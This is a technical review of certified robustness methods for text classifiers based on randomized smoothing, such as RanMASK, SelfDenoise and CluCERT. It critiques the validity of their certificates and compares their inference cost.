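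Clustering adds a further problem because whether a copy counts depends on which other copies the program drew. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a fixed number of independent votes, as Zeng and colleagues state when they use it for RanMASK. CluCERT's printed algorithm clusters the copies before it takes the count used to compute the bound.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 copies read as positive reviews and 480 as negative, and the clusters separate the two groups perfectly. The program keeps only the positive copies, so it counts 520 votes out of 520. The lower bound on the vote share is then 0.994, which is enough to certify the label against six changed words in a 40-word text at 90% masking. But an attacker who changes a single word can alter a tenth of the copies. If those copies all go from positive to negative, only 42% of all copies remain positive, the negative cluster becomes the largest,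 and the label changes. Even without an attack, another random draw of 1,000 copies could produce a negative majority and an equally strong certificate for the opposite label.

The theorem about clustering doesn't cover this case. Its premise is that clustering raises the correct label's share and lowers the others, and its conclusion is that the radius must grow. It doesn't bound how much the clusters change when the text changes. Even under that premise, the radius may not grow, because it is a whole number. In the 40-word example at 90% masking, raising a vote share from 0.80 to 0.84 leaves the radius at three words.

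A separate lemma shows that similar copies tend to receive the same label, so votes within a tight cluster vary little, even when nearly all of them are wrong.

### The factor γ and the maths problems

Like RanMASK, CluCERT multiplies the overlap probability by a factor that makes the test easier to pass. With more than two labels, the test is

p(top label) − p(runner-up) > 2γΔ

The paper credits the theorem to Levine and Feizi, whose certificate has no factor γ, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. CluCERT's proof defines γ as the highest probability that a copy changes its label, over all texts, all attacks of the permitted size and all masks that leave a changed word visible. A worst-case definition is sound, and in this respect it improves on RanMASK's β, which Zeng and colleagues define separately for each pair of original and altered text. But the proof also assumes that the filler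 is deterministic. If the classifier is deterministic too, each copy either changes its label or doesn't, so a single copy that one edit can flip makes γ equal to 1.

Wang and colleagues then replace γ with the vote share of the top label, as RanMASK does with β. They justify this in the appendix by assuming that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of how the classifier labels it. The assumption fails, as RanMASK's shortcut does, because an attacker doesn't choose words at random.

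The shortcut becomes more dangerous when there are many possible answers, because the top label can win with a small share of the votes, and γ shrinks with that share. For example, suppose the answer to a maths problem depends on one number, and each copy shows 30% of the words. The model solves every copy that shows the number, and its guesses on the rest are scattered enough that no wrong answer gets more than 5% of the votes. The right answer then leads by at least 25 points. With γ set to 0.3, the threshold for one changed word is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the problem passes, even though an attacker who changes the number removes every vote for the original answer. With γ set to 1, the threshold is 0.6 and the problem correctly fails.

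A more basic reason to doubt the results on GSM8K is that changing one word can change the answer to nearly any problem in a collection like this. For example, two problems might be identical except that a ticket costs 3 dollars in one and 4 dollars in the other, which gives them different answers. If the system solved both and certified both for one changed word, each certificate would imply that the two problems receive the same answer, so at most one of the certificates can be valid.

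CluCERT's reported mean and spread imply that at least 46% of the GSM8K problems received a radius of one or more. For those certificates to be valid, the system would have to solve each of those problems and still give the same answer after someone changed one of the numbers in it. A model that had memorised the benchmark might do this, but it would hardly count as robust.

The radii make more sense if the attacker must preserve the meaning, since a number has no useful synonym. Zeng and colleagues' formal definition of an attack excludes edits that would lead a human reader to choose another label. CluCERT's definition has no such condition and covers every text within the radius, "regardless of how the perturbations are constructed".

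RanMASK's average of 0.80 on GSM8K can't come from leaked synonyms, because RanMASK leaves the masks in place. The shortcut for γ could explain that average, if the program applied the same test to all the methods.

### The case for checking the meaning

Wang and colleagues have good reasons to check the copies. They argue that masks destroy a text's grammar and meaning, and that nothing verifies the words a language model guesses. The results with Alpaca and the earlier examples of wrong guesses support both complaints. Many real attacks also keep the meaning roughly intact, and a defence against those can reasonably use the meaning of the whole text. Looking up synonyms also takes little compute, and the paper reports a speed-up of about 6.8 times.

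The results under attack don't depend on the certificate, and they are fairly encouraging. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text and the success rates of two attack programs against Vicuna, where a lower rate is better for the defender.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.3% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.1% | 34.4% | 30.9% |
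| AG News | CluCERT | 84.3% | 29.8% | 26.9% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.2% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.4% | 44.6% | 35.7% |
| SST-2 | CluCERT | 91.0% | 41.3% | 31.2% |

CluCERT outperforms SelfDenoise by three to five points. Shortening the text accounts for one to four of those points, probably because it removes some of the altered words or makes the classifier rely more on the important ones. CluCERT may therefore be a modest improvement as a practical defence.

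The difficulty is specific to the certificate. A filter must compare a guess with the hidden word to determine whether the guess reversed its meaning. A filter given only the masked copy can check whether the guess fits the visible words, but words with opposite meanings often fit equally well.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to fill the gaps from the visible words alone. Gietz and Kalita do this with BERT, and Ji and colleagues do it with the classifying model itself. The ordinary certificate, with γ set to 1, would then apply to the shortened text if the program also stopped discarding copies or counted them as "no answer". This repair would give up the synonyms, which seem to account for most of CluCERT's lead.

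The shortening step can stay if the guarantee is clearly described as covering only the shortened text, but such a guarantee is of little use against someone who can edit the original. A stronger option is to mask the full text first and have the language model shorten each masked copy separately. Shortening would then be part of the base classifier, so the certificate would cover the full text, but each copy would need additional calls to the model.

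A defender who wants to keep the synonyms has to restrict the attacker to known synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026), which certifies classifiers against such attacks, defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the space of word vectors, and allows the attacker to replace any word with one of its synonyms. CluCERT's certificate would also limit the attacker to d changed words.

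This restriction isn't enough on its own, because two synonyms can have different lists of synonyms. Suppose the filler picks each replacement at random from a list, all lists have the same length, and the lists of the old and new words share a fraction s of their entries. A copy is then safe if the masks cover all d changed words and the filler happens to choose shared entries for them. The overlap probability Δ becomes

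Δ′ = 1 − (1 − Δ) × s^d

The table gives the vote share that a valid certificate would require for a 40-word text at 90% masking, calculated with this formula for two labels.

| Shared entries | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.777 |
| 98% | 0.618 | 0.724 | 0.820 |
| 90% | 0.690 | 0.846 | 0.973 |
| 80% | 0.780 | 0.983 | – |
| 50% | – | – | – |

The certificate depends on the smallest overlap an attacker can find among the permitted swaps. High overlap requires long synonym lists like SAFER's, but many WordNet entries have only a few synonyms. The filler must also choose at random, because if it always picked the closest synonym, two words with different closest synonyms would have no overlap.

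Full overlap is possible if the words fall into separate groups and the filler draws from the whole group. In that case, a simpler defence is to replace every word with a fixed representative of its group before classification. The attacker's swaps then have no effect, and the system doesn't need to vote.

Zeng and colleagues object to any defence that assumes a known list of synonyms, because a defender can't control which list an attacker uses. They point out that some attack programs draw on up to 50 synonyms per word, while others generate replacements with BERT or misspell words. A certificate for listed synonyms covers these replacements only if they are on the list. It would still be valid against an attacker limited to that list, whereas CluCERT's current radii are not valid against an unlimited attacker.

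Attacking CluCERT's certificates directly, as CertMoE did with RanMASK and SelfDenoise, would be the quickest way to find out how often they fail. Researchers could take texts with a certified radius of at least one, change one word in each, and count how many labels flip. Running the attack separately on the shortened and the full texts would show how much the shortening step contributes to the failures. To measure the benefit of the synonyms, researchers could repeat the original experiment with a context filler and γ set to 1, at the same masking rates.

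## Inference cost and the gain in radius compared

Every smoothing method has to run its base classifier on many copies of a text, so the cost of certifying one text is

cost = n × (cost of denoising one copy + cost of classifying one copy)

where n is the number of copies. A denoiser increases the amount in brackets. This is worthwhile if the denoiser also raises the vote share enough to certify more words, or to certify the same number with fewer copies.

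RanMASK has no denoiser, so each masked copy needs only one encoder pass. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to bound the vote share, or 6,000 passes per certified text. For 1,000 test texts, that is up to six million passes at each masking rate. MaskPure needs two encoder passes per copy, one to fill the gaps and one to classify the result.

SelfDenoise always makes 500 classification calls, one for each copy of the input. Filling the gaps takes another 500 calls, and in each one Alpaca writes out a whole sentence while tracking two candidate versions (beams). Ji and colleagues list running time as the method's main limitation and suggest developing language models specifically for denoising, but removing the masks instead of filling them already adds almost no computation.

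CluCERT uses 1,000 altered copies of each input and takes its replacement words mainly from a database. Wang and colleagues report that it is about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, but this estimate covers only the time needed to produce the copies. GPT-3.5 still has to classify those that pass the filter. If SelfDenoise spent 80% of its time producing copies and 20% classifying them, producing them 6.8 times faster would make the whole process about three times faster.

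That speed-up also depends on the step that invalidates CluCERT's certificate, because the synonym lookup needs the hidden words. Filling the gaps from context with a language model would bring back most of the computation. Shortening also takes little computation because it uses the full text. With six prompts, ranking the words takes six calls. A certificate for the full text would require shortening each masked copy separately, which takes 6,000 calls for 1,000 copies.

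### Why writing a sentence costs more than reading one

A language model can process all the tokens of an input in one pass, because they are all available from the start. It has to generate text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At about 1.3 tokens per word, a 40-word text has 52 tokens, so generating it takes 52 passes, each using all of the model's weights. Processing many copies together makes better use of the hardware, but the 52 passes still have to happen in order.

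The table estimates how many tokens each method processes for a 40-word news item. It excludes the fixed instructions and assumes [MASK] is one token for RoBERTa and about four for Alpaca, which has no special token for it. With two beams, Alpaca computes 104 tokens to write a 52-token sentence.

| Method | Copies | Tokens read per copy | Tokens written per copy | Total per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
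| RoBERTa, masks left in (90%) | 6,000 | 41 | 0 | 246,000 |
| Alpaca, masks left in (80%) | 500 | 138 | 1 | 69,500 |
| Alpaca, masks removed (80%) | 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,500 |
| Alpaca, gaps filled (50%) | 500 | 158 | 105 | 131,500 |

Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters. The standard version of Alpaca has seven billion parameters and RoBERTa-large has 355 million. By this estimate, filling the gaps takes about ten times as much computation as RanMASK, even with a twelfth as many copies. Removing the masks takes less than half as much as RanMASK.

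The fixed instructions can reverse the second result. Ji and colleagues' classification prompt for AG News contains four complete news items and is about 350 tokens long, far longer than the few words left in a copy. If the system reprocesses this prompt for every copy, mask removal takes about 14 times as much computation as RanMASK. But the prompt comes before the copy and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse that computation.

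### Predicting a label and certifying it

A deployed system may only need to predict labels, while the developer certifies a set of test texts to measure its robustness. Prediction usually takes far fewer copies than certification. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction in their attack tests, and Ji and colleagues used ten to protect Vicuna from jailbreaks.

Suppose a text has two possible labels and a vote share of 0.80. A vote over 11 copies then gives the right label about 99% of the time. At 90% masking, a 40-word text with this vote share has a certified radius of three words, but an attacker who changes three words could reduce the share to 0.523. The majority over all copies would still be right, but a system would need about 1,300 copies to find it with 95% probability. If the attacker changed only two words, the share would stay above 0.607 and about 60 copies would be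 enough.

A developer could therefore certify a classifier with thousands of copies, deploy it with 11, and offer much less protection than users would expect from the certified radius. The number of copies used in deployment should depend on how many changed words the system has to withstand.

### What a small sample can certify

A small sample can certify several words if all its copies receive the same label. In the 40-word example at 90% masking, 10 unanimous copies give a lower bound of 0.741 on the vote share at 95% confidence, which is enough to certify two words. The next table gives the smallest unanimous sample for each radius. The system also needs a few separate copies to choose the label first.

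| Certified radius in words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous copies needed | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 401 |

The first five words take 40 copies, and the sixth, which is the radius limit, takes ten times as many.

Samples as small as 40 copies work only when the vote share is very close to 1. All 40 copies agree about two-thirds of the time when the vote share is 0.99, but only 13% of the time when it is 0.95.

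For a weaker base classifier, better accuracy usually helps more than extra copies. Suppose the share of correct labels in the sample equals the true vote share. At a vote share of 0.80, certifying three words takes about 1,000 copies, and no number of copies can certify four. At 0.95, 100 copies are enough to certify four. A denoiser that raised the vote share from 0.80 to 0.95 but doubled the compute per copy would certify four words with the compute of 200 ordinary copies.

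*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison for an image, starting with one classifier and 1,000 noisy copies. Averaging the outputs of 50 classifiers raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving the single classifier 50 times as many copies raised it by only 28%. Similarly, in CR-UTP, five prompts on 1,000 copies did better than one prompt on 5,000.

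The same paper also reduces the computation such ensembles need by skipping the remaining classifiers once the first few agree. CR-UTP could do this without changing any result, because its five prompts decide each copy's label by majority vote, and if the first three agree, the other two can't change it.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

RanMASK, SelfDenoise and CluCERT draw a fixed number of copies per text, although some texts need far more than others. To certify the 40-word text for three changed words, the vote share must exceed 0.777. In theory, the best possible test needs about 26 copies on average if the true share is 0.95, and about 2,000 if it is 0.80.

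A program can't safely recompute the usual bound after every copy and stop as soon as it is high enough, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to produce a false certificate. Adaptive methods have to account for these repeated checks.

Horváth and colleagues choose the radius in advance and test it in up to four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. After each stage, the program certifies the input, gives up or moves to the next stage. Each stage may use only a quarter of the total allowance for error. On CIFAR-10 with a small radius, three-quarters of the attempts for one classifier ended after 100 copies. On average, this classifier used about 20 times fewer copies than the usual 100,000, and another used 34 times fewer. At a larger radius, the reduction was only five- to sixfold.

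*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimates the vote share from a small sample, then uses a table to find the smallest number of copies that should keep the loss of radius below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, this reduced certification time on ImageNet from 962 to 250 minutes. Inputs with vote shares near 1 receive more copies because the Gaussian radius rises steeply there. The printed procedure includes the first sample in the final count, even though that sample determined how many more copies to draw. This could raise the error rate above α. A fresh sample for the final count would prevent this.

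Voráček uses *confidence sequences*, whose bounds hold after every copy at once, so the program may stop at any time. One version recomputes the bounds only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives each check a smaller share of the error allowance α than the one before. Another simulates bets against each possible vote share and rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 1/α. Such large winnings are unlikely if the value is the true vote share, because the bets are then fair.

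On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' method. At a radius of 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623. With a retrained network, the reductions were smaller, between 17% and 47%.

All of these measurements come from images. RanMASK starts from 6,000 copies instead of 100,000, so stopping early saves less computation. But a radius in words is a whole number, which makes it easier to stop early without reducing the certified radius. In the 40-word example, a program can stop once its bounds place the vote share between 0.777 and 0.855, because every value in that range certifies exactly three words.

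Adaptive sampling also makes a good denoiser more attractive. If denoising raises the vote share from 0.80 to 0.95, the theoretical number of copies needed to certify three words falls from about 2,000 to 26. Each copy could then take up to 75 times as much compute before the denoiser increased the total. If the vote share is already 0.95 without a denoiser, adding one can save little compute.

### Paying once for training or repeatedly for denoising

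Noise-augmented fine-tuning takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning but doesn't slow later predictions. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on AG News, masked fine-tuning took 4.6 hours longer. If a graphics card can process 2,000 masked copies per second, a BERT filler adds three seconds to each text certified with 6,000 copies, so masked fine-tuning saves time overall after about 5,500 certified texts. For predictions with 100 copies, it saves time after about 330,000 texts.

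Trying several masking rates multiplies RanMASK's training time. Deleting words instead of masking them avoids much of this increase, because the shorter copies are faster to process in both training and inference.

Changing the base classifier means repeating the certification. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes Incremental Randomized Smoothing, which reuses results from the old classifier to certify a modified version. The survey calls inference cost in general a largely unexplored problem.

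### The systems side by side

The table covers the main text classifiers with reported certificates. "Weights" means the defender must be able to change the classifier, and "labels" means the defender needs only its final answers. In the last column, n is the number of copies.

| System | What is trained | Access needed | Noise | Base model | Radius reported | Doubts about the certificate | Calls per text |
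|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | Classifier | Weights | Masks | RoBERTa | Median of 5 words on AG News, 2 on SST-2 | Sets β to p; radii probably one word too high | n = 6,000 |
| CR-UTP | Prompt generator | Label scores | Masks | RoBERTa-large | 58.1% certified, radius not stated | Depends on how the program sets β | 5n = 5,000 |
| SAFER | Top layer of BERT | Weights | Synonyms | BERT | 87.4% of IMDB reviews, any number of swaps | Covers listed synonyms only | n |
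| Text-CRS | Classifier | Weights | Different for each type of edit | BERT or LSTM | Distances instead of numbers of words | Zero words for insertions and deletions on most texts | n |
| CERT-ED | Classifier | Weights | Deletion | RoBERTa | Median of 3 edits on AG News, 10 on spam | None apparent | n |
| AdaptDel | Classifier | Weights | Deletion, rate varies with the text | Text classifier | Covers up to 10³⁰ times as many texts as earlier methods | None apparent | n |
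| MaskPure | BERT filler | Labels | Masks, then filling | BERT | Median of 2 words on AG News | Same two problems as RanMASK | 2n |
| DiffTextPure | Nothing in the detector | Labels | Masks or random tokens | GPT-4o | Average of 2.02 tokens on harmful requests | Valid only with a very low threshold for flagging | 2n, or more with a diffusion model |
| SelfDenoise, filling | Nothing | Labels | Masks, then filling | Alpaca | Budgets of less than one word | Certifies no changed words | 2n = 1,000 |
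| SelfDenoise, removal | Nothing | Labels | Masks, then removal | Alpaca | Budgets of up to 10% of the words | Probably sets β to p; unclear rounding | n = 500 |
| CluCERT | Nothing | Labels | Synonyms | GPT-3.5 | Average of 3.51 words on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2 | Hidden words affect the copies; filtering changes the vote share | Up to 1,000, plus shortening |

Most of these radii can't be compared directly because the systems allow different edits and use different voting thresholds. CluCERT also counts changes to a shortened text. Averages and medians can't be treated as equivalent either, especially when many texts have a radius of zero.

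The most useful comparison is between RanMASK and CERT-ED, because Huang and colleagues tested both with the same model and training settings. CERT-ED, which deletes words instead of masking them, offers a broader guarantee with shorter inputs. Its median radius on AG News at a 90% noise rate was one word lower than RanMASK's, but the shortcut for β may explain the difference.

MaskPure and RanMASK have equal reported medians on AG News at masking rates between 40% and 70%, although their encoders differ. MaskPure uses twice as many encoder passes but does not require retraining the classifier.

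Ji and colleagues tested SelfDenoise and a version of RanMASK in the same experiments, but didn't fine-tune Alpaca for either method, so the gain doesn't show that denoising works better than fine-tuning. CluCERT's comparison has the same limitation, because its versions of RanMASK and SelfDenoise both used GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning.

The evaluations of the systems in the table do not directly compare denoising with noise-augmented fine-tuning on the same language model. Such a test could fine-tune one copy of an open model on intact news items and another on masked ones. The first would classify texts with the masks filled in and texts with the masks removed, while the second would classify masked texts directly. A third copy, fine-tuned on texts with the masks removed, would show whether the two approaches work better together, as they did in Carlini and colleagues' image experiments.

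The methods should also be compared using the same amount of computation rather than the same number of copies. If filling in a masked sentence takes ten times as much computation as classifying it, filling and classifying 500 copies takes as much as classifying 5,500 unfilled ones. The extra copies give the method without the denoiser a tighter bound on its vote share, and the denoiser would have to overcome that advantage to count as an improvement.
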